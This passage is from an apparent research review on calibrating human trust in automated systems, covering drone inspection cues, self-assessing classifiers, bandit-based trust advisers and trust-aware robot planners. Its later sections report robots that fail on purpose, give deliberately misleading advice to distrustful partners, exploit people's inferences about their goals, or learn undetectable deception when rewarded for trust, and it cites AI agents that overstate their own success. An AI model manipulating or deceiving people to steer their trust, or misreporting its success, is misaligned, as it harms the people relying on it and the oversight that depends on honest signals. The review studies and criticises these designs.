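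This definition excludes mistaken beliefs that do no harm. If the drone is right 90% of the time and the operator 75%, an operator who thinks the drone is perfect is still right to use it. But operators can also count as over-trusting the drone because they misjudge their own accuracy. Suppose instead that the drone is right 50% of the time, and the operator knows this but underestimates their own accuracy as 40%. Choosing automatic inspection then counts as over-trust, although the operator's trust matches the drone's reliability.

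People may also choose automatic inspection to save time. Participants had 510 seconds to inspect 22 checkpoints, and Okamura and Yamada expected each one to take about 20 seconds with automatic inspection or 25 seconds by hand, including the flight. At that pace, someone could inspect up to 14 by hand and still finish, but someone who had lost time steering would have good reason to leave more to the drone. The researchers suggest multiplying *M* by a number below 1 when operators have such reasons, though finding the right number would take more experiments.

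The software flags every automatic choice made while *M* is greater than *A*. It shows a cue only if it also flagged at least one of the previous two checkpoints. In the sequence below, bad weather begins at checkpoint 7.

| Checkpoint | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Auto | Auto | Manual | Auto | Manual | Manual | Auto |
| Flag | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
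| Flags at previous two | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cue | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |

An operator who chose automatic inspection at every third checkpoint would never see a cue. The cue appears just after the operator chooses, so it mainly affects later choices. Okamura and Yamada's results list no cues before checkpoint 9, so the software may have waited slightly longer than this rule implies.

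### What the cues changed

The researchers recruited 194 people online. At each checkpoint, participants chose between seeing the drone's verdict and judging a photo of the road themselves, and they never learned the correct answer. The drone was right 90% of the time at the first six checkpoints. Then a thunderstorm darkened the screen and the drone's reliability fell to 50%, no better than chance. An indicator in the corner showed the drone's reliability throughout. Participants also knew from the instructions that people who judged the photos themselves were right 75% of the time on average, and that weather could affect the drone.

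One group received no cues. The others saw a red warning triangle, heard a falling tone, saw a cartoon drone with expressive eyes, or read the message "This choice might not be a good idea." The analysis covers 116 people. The bad-weather figures come from checkpoints 10 to 15.

| Cue | People | Manual inspection, good weather | Manual inspection, bad weather | Sensitivity, bad weather | Accuracy, bad weather |
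|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 15% | 22% | 0.38 | 60% |
| Triangle | 18 | 11% | 37% | 0.52 | 62% |
| Tone | 22 | 20% | 42% | 0.61 | 65% |
| Message | 29 | 17% | 63% | 0.92 | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 19 | 20% | 37% | 0.54 | 62% |

Without cues, the small rise in manual inspection was not statistically significant. Manual inspection rose significantly with every type of cue, but only the message group differed significantly from the group without cues. The message group also had significantly higher sensitivity (d′), which here measures how well the operator and drone together distinguished roads with potholes from roads without them.

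Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, probably because the experiment was too small to detect a difference. People were right in roughly 87% of their manual inspections in bad weather. Raising the share of manual inspections from 22% to 63% should therefore raise accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the observed difference was 12 points. But these figures include only six inspections per person, about two of them with potholes, so individual scores were very rough.

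It is less clear whether the message changed anyone's trust. It came close to telling people they had pressed the wrong button, and they may simply have obeyed. Okamura and Yamada suggest that it worked best because it mentioned the choice, which hinted at what to do next. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes people whose beliefs don't respond to feedback from people whose beliefs change while their reliance stays the same. The participants without cues could have been either kind, since some may have missed the reliability indicator and others may have noticed it without changing what they did. A single trust rating during the storm would have helped tell them apart.

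### Missing participants and known answers

The analysis excluded 78 people who had steered the drone off the route and run out of time. If the five groups began with about 39 people each, the message group kept about three-quarters of its members and the triangle group fewer than half. The people who remained may have differed between groups in skill or patience, so the comparison between cues is less reliable than it would normally be with random assignment.

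The software also had information that a real system would lack, because the experimenters set the drone's reliability themselves. They assumed that people would do worse than the drone in good weather and better in bad weather, partly because earlier research had found that people recognise degraded images better than software does. The results supported this on average, with people right in 81% of manual inspections in good weather. But these figures came only from people who had chosen to inspect by hand, who may have been better at it than the others.

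In their second drone experiment that year, reported in *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, Okamura and Yamada first had 32 other people do the inspections by hand. They were right 83% of the time in good weather and 79% in bad weather, compared with 88% and 50% for the drone. This confirms that the drone was better than the average operator in good weather and worse in bad weather. But the gap in good weather was only five points, so quite a few people were probably better than the drone, and a cue would discourage them from inspecting by hand even though they did it well.

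The main part of that experiment had 70 participants and 24 checkpoints, and the weather changed after every eight checkpoints. The message now appeared for both over-trust and under-trust. The time limit was longer, at 20 minutes, and everyone finished within it.

| Weather | Cues | Manual inspection in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Good, bad, good | No | 23%, 28%, 26% |
| Good, bad, good | Yes | 19%, 50%, 22% |
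| Bad, good, bad | No | 46%, 32%, 63% |
| Bad, good, bad | Yes | 45%, 22%, 71% |

By the second spell of bad weather, people without cues had also learned to inspect by hand, and their sensitivity was 0.67, close to the 0.73 of people with cues. The cues may therefore help people learn sooner what they would learn from experience anyway, at least when the weather makes the change so obvious. The tests compared periods within each group but did not directly compare people with and without cues, so the evidence that cues help is weaker here than in the first experiment.

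### Constant and selective displays

Okamura and Yamada present their cues as an alternative to displaying reliability all the time, which had worked well for pilots. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the others saw its continually updated confidence. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, were more likely to reverse a first response that wasn't working, and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely.

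The two results are compatible. McGuirl and Sarter compared a changing display with a fixed figure, whereas everyone in the drone experiments saw the changing indicator. So the drone results show that adding a cue to the display can help, but they can't show that the display was useless. The pilots also had much more practice with their aid than the drone operators had after the storm began.

Even when a constant display works, people may stop looking at it, and a robot that announced its confidence aloud before every task would soon become annoying. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, looked for when showing confidence would make a difference. They criticise the 2020 rule for counting wrong choices without considering the tasks involved. Someone who sees a machine fail at one kind of task will probably doubt it most on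 similar tasks.

The Pred-RC system uses a neural network to predict the chance that a person will delegate the next task to an AI model, both if they see the AI's confidence and if they don't. It shows the confidence if doing so would bring the chance of delegation close enough to the AI's chance of success. In the experiment, people either typed the characters in distorted images themselves or delegated the task to the AI. For one image, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The network predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would delegate if they saw the AI's confidence and a 34.9% chance if they didn't. Showing it would shrink the gap between the chances of delegation and success from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the system did, and the person correctly delegated.

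Among 52 participants, choices stayed about equally good when Pred-RC showed the AI's confidence less often. In a comparison group that saw the confidence at random times, choices got worse as it appeared less often. Pred-RC also made mistakes, such as predicting a 96% chance that one participant would delegate to the AI just after that participant had watched it fail three times in a row.

When the AI has an 85% chance of success, Pred-RC's target is an 85% chance of delegation. This is the same mistake made by the insurance clerk who accepted 80% of recommendations at random. The mistake probably made little difference in the experiment because the estimated chances were mostly near 0% or 100%. Fukuchi and Yamada also leave out the person's own ability, which the 2020 rule included.

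### An image classifier that asked for help

Even a well-timed display is useful only if the confidence figure tends to fall when the machine is wrong. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025) tested a way to improve that figure in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*. Participants worked with a neural network that sorted photos into ten classes, such as cats and ships. For each photo, the classifier indicated whether it needed help, and the participant then had five seconds to decide whether to take over and type the label.

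A classifier of this kind gives each class a probability and picks the most probable one. Designers often treat that probability as confidence, but it can be high for a wrong label because ordinary training doesn't force it to match accuracy. Warmsley and colleagues trained a second network on the classifier's internal features to output 1 when the classifier's label was correct and 0 when it was wrong. In their tests, the second network's scores separated right from wrong labels much more clearly than the usual probabilities. The classifier was 80% accurate with either confidence measure.

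Another network predicted each participant's trust, which participants rated from 0 to 100 after every image. It used whether the classifier had been right, how confident the classifier was, and whether the participant had gone along with the classifier's requests. Its predictions were typically off by less than 2 points. The ratings were probably easy to predict, because participants rated their overall trust so far and could see their previous and average ratings.

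In the first round, with eight people, the system requested help whenever the classifier's confidence was below a threshold, initially 50%. The threshold fell by 5 points if the person ignored a request and rose by 5 if the person took over without one. For example, if the person ignored a request made at 48% confidence, the threshold would fall to 45%, and a later image at 47% would not trigger a request. In the second round, with eight more people, a network replaced this rule. It used predicted trust and the classifier's confidence to predict whether the person would help, and was right about 83% of the time in tests beforehand.

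Both methods adapt to what people do, even when people should do something else. An over-trusting person who keeps ignoring requests will get fewer of them under the threshold rule, and a network that predicts refusals could have the same effect.

Each participant labelled 50 photos with each version of the classifier. The table shows averages from the first round.

| | Usual probability | Learned self-assessment |
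|---|---|---|
| Classifier errors that the person let through, of 10 | 4.75 | 2.37 |
| Unnecessary takeovers, of 40 | 9.37 | 4.1 |
| Team accuracy | 90% | 95% |

People took over less often with learned self-assessment but corrected more errors. The insurance clerk's d′, calculated from these averages, is about 0.8 with the usual probability and 2.0 with learned self-assessment. Trust was also higher with learned self-assessment, by 34% in the first round and 52% in the second. A rule that subtracted the classifier's accuracy from trust could wrongly flag this as growing over-trust, but people had good reason to trust a classifier whose help requests were well timed.

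The experiment gives much less evidence about the value of predicting trust. Both versions of the classifier used the same method for deciding when to ask for help, and the first round produced clear gains with a threshold that didn't use predicted trust. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories with experience of AI. They could also recognise a ship at a glance, so their help was nearly always worth having, which wouldn't be true in a harder task.

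### A contextual bandit that judged whose answer to trust

Even if a machine can't assess itself, other software may be able to learn from its past results when it fails. *Dynamic Trust Calibration Using Contextual Bandits* (Henrique and Santos, 2025) does this with a contextual bandit. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward for each choice. A contextual bandit also uses information about each case, which here includes the facts, the AI's answer and the person's answer. The algorithm estimates the best answer and marks either answer as trustworthy if it agrees with that estimate.

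Henrique and Santos measure miscalibration by the reward that a team loses:

*T* = *G* − *g*

where *G* is the highest possible total reward and *g* is the total the team earned. If one correct prediction earns one point, a team with 1,537 correct predictions out of 2,400 has a *T* of 863. This measure also counts cases where the person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. Such cases may call for better evidence rather than a different level of trust.

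They tried three algorithms. The linear one gives each possible answer a score of

*θ* · *x* + √(*x*ᵀ*V*⁻¹*x*)

Here *x* is the list of case details, *θ* is the set of weights learned for that answer, and *V* summarises the earlier cases in which the algorithm chose it. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a bonus that is larger when the algorithm has rarely chosen that answer in similar cases, so that it also tries uncertain options. The other two algorithms used a decision tree and a small neural network.

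Henrique and Santos ran all three on records from earlier experiments. In one, people predicted whether speed daters would want to meet again, earning one point per correct prediction. In another, people estimated the risk that released defendants would violate the terms of their release. In a third, doctors diagnosed growths in the colon from video, gaining or losing a point each time. The table gives total rewards for one condition from each of the first two datasets and for all the diagnoses.

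| Task | Maximum | AI alone | Person with AI | Best algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed dating | 2,400 | 1,680 | 1,537 | 2,263 (linear) |
| Defendants | 1,100,000 | 663,560 | 635,340 | 744,700 (decision tree) |
| Colon diagnoses | 8,619 | 6,303 | 5,979 | 7,858 (neural network) |

These are gains of 47%, 17% and 31% over the person with AI. Henrique and Santos report increases of 10% to 38%, which seem to be the algorithms' gains over the AI alone.

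The speed-dating gain probably overstates how well the method would handle new cases. People probably all judged the same 30 pairs of daters, because the number of predictions in each condition is a multiple of 30 and the AI is right exactly 70% of the time. An algorithm that learns the result after every prediction could memorise those 30 answers without learning when to trust a prediction.

The result for defendants has a different problem, because the decision tree may have beaten people by exploiting the scoring. It earned exactly the same total in 100 runs with the cases in different orders, and that total is a multiple of 100, as would happen if it gave every defendant a risk of zero. The reward was 100 minus the distance between the estimate and the outcome, which was 0 for compliance and 100 for a violation. Suppose 32% of defendants violate their terms. An estimate of 30% for everyone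 earns 0.68 × 70 + 0.32 × 30, or about 57 points per case, while an estimate of zero earns 68. A decision tree that always estimated zero would also mark a sensible estimate of 30% as untrustworthy.

A different algorithm did best on each dataset, and some did worse than the people they were supposed to guide, such as the decision tree, which earned only 960 points on speed dating. The gains also rest on the assumption that people would always follow the algorithms' advice, since nobody in these experiments saw it. Henrique and Santos acknowledge that they still have to test their method with users, and that it needs prompt and accurate feedback. A court, for example, may wait months to learn whether a defendant has violated the terms of release.

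### When the machine is confidently wrong

The drone software, Pred-RC, the image classifier and the bandits all need a good estimate of when the machine will fail. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) shows how a poor estimate can mislead a calibration system from the start. The system compared trust with reliability while 15 people used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. Its first estimate of reliability was 0.925, the underlying model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. People's initial trust scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, so the system classed all 15 as under-trusting before the chatbot had answered anything. It normally responded to under-trust by telling people they could rely on the chatbot.

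The system found a mismatch at 103 of 144 steps. When it detected over-trust and showed only a warning to check the output, estimated trust stayed the same 21 times out of 26. That warning was the same each time and didn't point to a particular error, whereas the drone message followed a specific choice to which the operator had an obvious alternative.

A calibration system can do more harm when it overestimates the machine's reliability. Suppose a camera fault reduces the drone's reliability to 50%, but the software still estimates 90%. Operators who rely on the drone get no warning. If an operator notices the bad results and switches to manual inspection, the software will treat this as under-trust. After two manual choices, the software from the second drone experiment could discourage the operator with the message "This choice might not be a good idea."

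When the image classifier is confident but wrong, it produces no request for help. The better its past requests have been, the less reason people have to check when it makes none. Warmsley and colleagues acknowledge that no known method can guarantee accurate self-assessment, especially in new situations.

People often don't notice on their own that an AI is overconfident. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had people identify cities from photos with an AI that was right 70% of the time. When the AI averaged 80% confidence, only 26% of participants recognised that it was overconfident. This group's rate of misuse (adopting wrong advice) was 41%, compared with 28% for people whose AI averaged 70% confidence. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the overconfidence and gave them feedback during practice.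 Most then recognised it and misuse fell, but they also rejected more good advice, so their overall results did not improve.

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, found that people can learn to correct for an AI's overconfidence if they get feedback on every answer. Their 200 participants judged whether an AI was right using only its stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, their accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. But this AI was consistently more confident when it was right, so people only had to raise the confidence level they required (their criterion, in signal detection terms) from about 50% to about 75%. When the AI was more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. Moving the criterion can't help if right and wrong answers come with the same confidence, because there is no pattern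 to learn.

Current AI agents often overestimate their own success. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) found that all eight models tested were overconfident about both their progress during a task and its final outcome. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents predicted success 77% of the time but achieved it only 22% of the time. Asking the agents to look for bugs in the work produced the best-calibrated estimates.

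Suppose a programmer who would succeed at 60% of a set of tasks by hand works with an agent like that. If the drone software's rule used the agent's own estimate of 77%, it would classify the programmer's decision to work by hand as under-trust, because 77% is higher than 60%. If the programmer followed the cue, their success rate would fall from 60% to 22%.

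## Robots that choose their actions to change a partner's trust

The warnings in the drone experiments changed what operators saw but not how the drone worked. A robot can also influence trust through its own actions, for example by doing easy jobs first so that people see it succeed. In 2018, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues built a robot that plans this way, and they extended the work in 2020. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a robot arm that clears a table with a person.

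The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. The robot reaches for one object at a time, and the person either lets it continue or steps in and picks the object up. The robot could handle all five objects, but in one of the researchers' studies, newcomers stopped it from moving the glass because they were afraid the glass would break.

### Planning around a hidden level of trust

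The robot plans with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a task as a set of states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each new state, and a reward for the result. It is partially observable if the robot can't see part of the state. The robot assigns probabilities to the hidden part, updates them as evidence comes in, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward over the rest of the task. It may therefore choose an action that brings little immediate reward but reveals or changes something useful for later.

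| Part of the model | In the table-clearing task |
|---|---|
| Visible state | Which objects are still on the table |
| Hidden state | The person's trust, from 1 to 7 |
| Robot's actions | Which object to reach for next |
| Evidence about trust | Whether the person steps in |
| How trust changes | Up after a success, down after a failure, level or slightly down after the person steps in |
| Response model | The chance that the person steps in, given their trust and the object |

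The rewards make some objects much riskier than others.

| Outcome | Bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot moves it | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot drops it | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person picks it up | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's chance of success is *p*, letting it try the glass earns an average of 3*p* − 9(1 − *p*) points, which is positive only when *p* is above 75%. For the can, *p* has to be above 67%. Letting the robot try a bottle can't lose any points.

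In the response model, the chance that a person lets the robot continue rises gradually with *v*, the value they expect from doing so, because people don't switch at an exact threshold. That chance is 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᵛ). Someone who thinks the robot has a 60% chance of moving the glass successfully expects −1.8 points and lets it continue only 14% of the time. If watching the robot move the bottles raises that estimate to 90%, the expected value becomes 1.8 and the chance of letting it continue rises to 86%. For a robot that never drops anything, the glass is then worth 2.6 points on average instead of 0.4, which is the reason to move the bottles first.

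Chen and colleagues fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online and rated their trust after each move. A model that included trust predicted interventions slightly better than one that didn't (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4). The model with trust also had more parameters, so this is weak evidence that trust improves the predictions.

### The experiments

In the main experiments the robot always succeeded, so every intervention was unnecessary. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The comparison robot, which assumed that people's willingness to step in never changes, moved the glass first, then the can, and finally the bottles.

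In the online experiment, 101 people worked with the trust-aware robot and 100 with the comparison robot. Another 20 people worked with a real arm, ten with each version. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments. Online, people with the trust-aware robot stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can than people with the comparison robot. With the real arm, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

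Average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups, even though the trust-aware teams did better. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so people who let the comparison robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust in it. The trust-aware robot seems to have done better by reaching for the glass when trust was already high, not by producing more trust overall.

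The experiments don't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. A fixed rule to move the safest objects first would probably have worked just as well. The comparison robot was also easy to beat. If people's willingness to step in never changes, every order yields the same total reward, and this robot apparently started with the glass only because its planner discounted later rewards by 1% per step. A robot that moved the objects in random order would have been a tougher comparison.

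### Dropping bottles on purpose

Chen and colleagues also calculated what the robot should do if it dropped the glass 90% of the time. Letting it try would then lose 7.8 points on average, so the person should pick up the glass instead. Because the robot had no way to communicate this, the researchers allowed it to fail on purpose, and they cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3.

In the resulting plan, the robot reaches for the can first to test the person's trust. If the person steps in, trust is probably low already, so the robot goes for the glass next, expecting them to step in again. If the person lets it take the can, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles before it reaches for the glass. Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points of reward, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. At the original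 reward of 1 per bottle, the increase would need to be nearly 40 percentage points.

A robot that planned only to maximise trust would instead start with the glass, because trust is lowest at the beginning and the person is most likely to step in before seeing the robot fail. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.65 points, compared with −1.36 for the policy that maximised the team's reward.

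High trust, accurate trust and good team performance are three different goals here. A person with high trust lets the robot try the glass and probably loses 9 points. A person with accurate trust leaves the bottles and the can to the robot and picks up the glass, which earns 2.9 points. The robot's deliberate failures improve performance slightly by making trust less accurate, since they lead the person to think the robot is bad with bottles.

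Chen and colleagues describe this as calibrating trust. But their model has a single trust score for all objects, so the robot can't lower trust in its handling of the glass without also lowering trust in its handling of everything else. They acknowledge that separate scores for different functions might be more accurate. A warning light that came on before the robot reached for the glass could recover much of the difference between −1.36 and 2.9, and people would still trust the robot with the bottles. No participants worked with the robot that failed on purpose, so it is unclear how they would react if they found out the failures were deliberate.

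### Advice to people who might do the opposite

Most research on trust-aware planning concerns a robot that works while a person supervises, according to *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that gives advice instead. A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site and recommends whether the person should put on heavy protective gear before going in. Adding health losses to a fifth of the time costs gives these totals:

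| | Person wears gear | Person goes without |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The simulation uses the Beta model to track trust, which is the probability that the person follows the robot's advice. Guo and colleagues compared two assumptions about what the person does when not following it. Under the "reverse psychology" model, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends, while under the "disuse" model, the person ignores the advice and decides independently.

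Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance of a threat, and trust is 0.3. The average loss is 59.9 with gear and 99.6 without it, so wearing gear is the better choice. Someone who does the opposite when distrustful will wear gear 30% of the time if the robot recommends it and 70% of the time if the robot recommends going without. For the disuse model, suppose the person would wear gear 60% of the time on their own judgement.

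| Robot's advice | Expected cost, reverse psychology | Expected cost, disuse |
|---|---|---|
| Wear gear (honest) | 87.7 | 71.0 |
| Go without (misleading) | 71.8 | 82.9 |

Under reverse psychology, where a person who doesn't follow the robot's advice does the opposite, a robot designed to get the best result for the team will give bad advice whenever trust is below 0.5. When the threat appears, the person sees that the robot was wrong and trusts it less, so its next bad advice tends to work even better. Near 0.5, where the person is almost equally likely to follow the advice or do the opposite, the robot does best by lowering trust, because failures change trust faster than successes do.

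Under disuse, advice can only make the recommended action more likely. Honest advice is therefore better at any level of trust above zero, provided the robot assesses the danger more accurately than the person does and has the same goal.

Probably few people routinely do the opposite of what a robot recommends. The evidence that Guo and colleagues cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people. The people who followed a poor robot guide during the staged fire don't fit either model. Planning for reverse psychology when people actually ignore the robot's advice lowers the team's score. In a simulation with an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33, the team scored −809, compared with −711 when the robot made the right assumption.

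### People who assume that a robot's actions are informative

A robot can also mislead people who trust it. In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) studied people who don't know a robot's objective and try to infer it from its behaviour. If the robot fetches one plate at a time, they assume it has difficulty carrying two.

In one example, a person and a robot set a table over two rounds. Each can bring up to two plates per round, and each gets more reward when there are more plates on the table and when the other carries them. If the person knows how easy carrying is for the robot, the robot brings all four plates, for a reward of 2.4 to the robot and 4 to the person. If the person doesn't know, the robot can bring one plate and stop. The person then concludes that carrying is hard for the robot and brings two more. The robot's reward rises to 2.8, the person's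 falls to 2, and the table has three plates instead of four.

A person who considers that the robot may be misleading them leaves the carrying to the robot if they already have good reason to think it finds carrying easy. If they have little prior knowledge, they still end up carrying the two plates themselves.

Losey and Sadigh then had ten people balance a simulated pole with a robot. In some trials the robot helped throughout. In others it pushed the pole the wrong way at the start so that people would take over. People did more of the work in those trials, although the pole stayed upright for less of the time. They also wrongly concluded that the robot wasn't trying to keep it upright. Agreement that this was its goal fell from 5.6 to 3.5 out of 7, but people were about as confident as before that they understood the robot.

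Misleading a partner may have good uses. Losey and Sadigh mention rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can leave the patient with too little to do. In a simulation of two partners pushing a table, the misleading actions even improved performance for both. But the person is trusting the robot's purpose, one of Lee and See's three bases of trust, and a record of the robot's successes and failures would not show that this trust was misplaced.

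### Rewarding the robot for trust

To discourage misleading advice, Guo and colleagues gave the robot a bonus whenever its advice turned out to be right. The bonus is about 30 points at the first site and shrinks to almost nothing at the last. In the example above, honest advice is 80 percentage points more likely than misleading advice to earn the bonus. At the first site, that adds about 24 points on average, more than the 16 that misleading advice saves. At the last site, the bonus is too small to change the robot's choice, so it still misleads.

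The table shows average results for an accurate robot and initial trust of 0.33. A score closer to zero is better.

| What distrustful people do | What the robot assumes | Bonus | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The opposite | The opposite | No | −768 | 0.22 |
| The opposite | The opposite | Yes | −833 | 0.35 |
| Ignore the advice | The opposite | No | −809 | 0.22 |
| Ignore the advice | The opposite | Yes | −763 | 0.35 |
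| Ignore the advice | They ignore it | No | −711 | 0.48 |

If distrustful people really do the opposite of what the robot advises, the bonus lowers the team's score by 65 points. If they ignore the advice, the bonus raises the score by 46, because the robot acts less often on a wrong assumption. I think this is the best argument for the bonus, since designers will rarely be sure how distrustful people behave. When initial trust was 0.67, the bonus barely changed the score.

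The size of the bonus was a guess, however. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, worked out how to limit what it can cost. They give each state of trust a score, Φ, and pay the robot for changes in that score:

bonus = *γ* × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

Here *γ* is the discount on future rewards. Without discounting, the total reward for changing the trust score depends only on the first and last scores. A robot that takes the score from 4 to 3 and then to 6 receives −1 and then 3, which adds up to the same 2 it would receive for going straight from 4 to 6. It therefore gains no extra reward by destroying trust and rebuilding it. The robot also has no incentive to give up more task reward than it can gain through a better final score, and designers can set the scale of Φ to keep that gain below a chosen limit.

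In simulations with reverse psychology, letting the robot sacrifice up to 30 points made it honest at more levels of trust, and letting it sacrifice up to 300 made it honest at most of them. The 300-point limit is generous, because the 2021 missions used the same penalties and lost only about 50 points per site. The limit therefore equals the team's normal loss at six sites, though the robot may sacrifice less.

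The same method can reward the robot for moving trust towards a target instead of only increasing it. That would suit a designer who wants trust to match the robot's reliability, but the designer would need to know that reliability to choose the target. The researchers described this version but did not simulate it.

A more serious problem is that a reward for trust discourages only deception that people discover. *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) simulates a card game in which players discard cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows whether the opponent is cheating advises its partner on whether to challenge. The partner finds out whether the advice was right only by challenging, which turns the cards over.

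When Yu and colleagues trained the robot only to help its team win, it successfully used reverse psychology on its distrustful partner 3,484 times when the cards would expose the trick and 454 times when the trick would stay hidden. Adding a reward for trust when trust was low cut the exposed cases to 192 but raised the hidden ones to 1,468, so much of the remaining trust depended on deception that the partner couldn't detect. When trust was low, the partner chose correctly 42% of the time with this robot, compared with 73% with the robot trained only to win and 53% with random advice. The researchers still present the result as a good balance between trust and performance.

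Experiments with people suggest a similar risk when a robot fails. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) fitted a model to participants' behaviour. According to the model, a long explanation was the best way to repair low trust, but denial was the best way to avoid losing trust after a failure. The researchers plan to use the model to manage trust in real time. If they rewarded a robot only for trust, it could learn to deny its mistakes.

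### Matching the person's values

In *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) changed the model of the person instead of the reward. In their version of the search task, a person who doesn't follow the advice usually picks whichever option they expect to be better. As with disuse, advice can only make the recommended action more likely, so the robot has no reason to recommend the opposite of the action its reward favors. They report that this change removes the manipulation and the need for a trust bonus, as long as the robot and the person have the same values.

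That condition matters because if the robot in the 2021 example gave time its full weight instead of a fifth of it, people who trusted it more would get hurt more often. Wearing gear at a site with a threat would carry a penalty of 301 and going without would carry 150, so the robot would never recommend gear, however dangerous the site. It could also build trust at safe sites with advice that suits the person, then rely on that trust at dangerous ones.

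Bhat and colleagues had a robot learn from each person's choices how that person weighs health against time. Twelve engineering students each completed three missions of 40 sites. They trusted the robot most, and agreed with it most often, when it adopted their priorities. When it learned their priorities but kept its own, trust after the mission was significantly lower.

This doesn't show that the adaptive robot gave better advice. People may trust a robot that recommends what they already wanted to do, and if someone takes foolish risks to save time, such a robot would advise taking more. The adaptive robot's advantage may also have come from the other robots' default priorities, which weren't based on any knowledge of what people usually want. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), which reports two experiments with people, adapting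 to the individual did not seem to improve trust or team performance when the robot started with an informed estimate of people's priorities.

### Tests with people over repeated encounters

Trust and performance can improve together. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation*, Natarajan, Xue and colleagues (2024) had people steer a robot across a simulated frozen lake. The person and the robot each had partly wrong information about which squares were slippery, and the robot could block a move or take control.

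In the first study, which analysed data from 29 people, teams scored best when the robot took control, but most people liked that style least. Most preferred a robot that blocked the move and explained why, although the explanations didn't improve scores. In the second study, with 25 people, the robot estimated how likely each person was to comply and used this to choose when and how to step in. It achieved higher scores and more trust than a robot that followed a fixed rule, and 68% of people liked it best. But the fixed-rule robot planned only a short way ahead, so some of the gain may have come from better planning rather than from modelling the person.

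Each person played only two rounds with each robot, and people adapt over longer periods. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) tested a self-driving car that tried to make other drivers slow down, for example by merging in front of them. Forty-five people chose their responses online and ten drove a simulator, with 36 encounters each. The car influenced them at first, but by the end they yielded less often or had learned to avoid it. The researchers then designed a planner that accounts for this adaptation. In tests with 11 people facing a drone and 20 driving alongside a car, the robots kept their influence better with this planner over more than 25 encounters.

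Such planners can keep their influence by being unpredictable, but this is likely to reduce people's trust in them. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off with 30 people in a driving simulator. Each person met three versions of a merging car 20 times. One moved predictably and signalled that it would yield, one kept people uncertain, and one switched between these behaviours depending on how well its recent merges had gone.

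Median trust was 5 out of 7 for the predictable car, 2 for the unpredictable one and 3 for the one that switched. People increasingly exploited the predictable car by refusing to let it in. The switching car deterred this behavior significantly more than the predictable car did, and about as much as the unpredictable one. Mun and colleagues conclude that switching keeps the car's influence while limiting the loss of trust, though a median of 3 is still low.

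The low trust in the unpredictable car may well have been accurate. The question was whether people trusted the car to behave safely, and its planner chose actions to keep them unsure of what it would do. "Performance" also means something different here than in the robot arm's table task. The person and the robot arm shared a reward, whereas the car succeeded by getting the other driver to give way. To find out which car is best for everyone on the road, researchers would need to count both drivers' delays and any near misses.

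## Driver-assistance systems that withdraw automation from inattentive drivers

Many cars on sale withdraw automation from a driver who stops supervising it, whereas most adaptive systems take over work from an operator who is performing badly. The cars' driver-assistance systems steer, brake and accelerate, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The engineering body SAE International classifies this as Level 2, or partial, automation.

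Withdrawing automation makes an inattentive driver steer again, much as participants in the flight-simulator experiments had to monitor the engine gauges again. It may also discourage inattention by penalising it. But the driver has to take over when the car's sensors suggest they are least prepared.

### From the first reminder to the lockout

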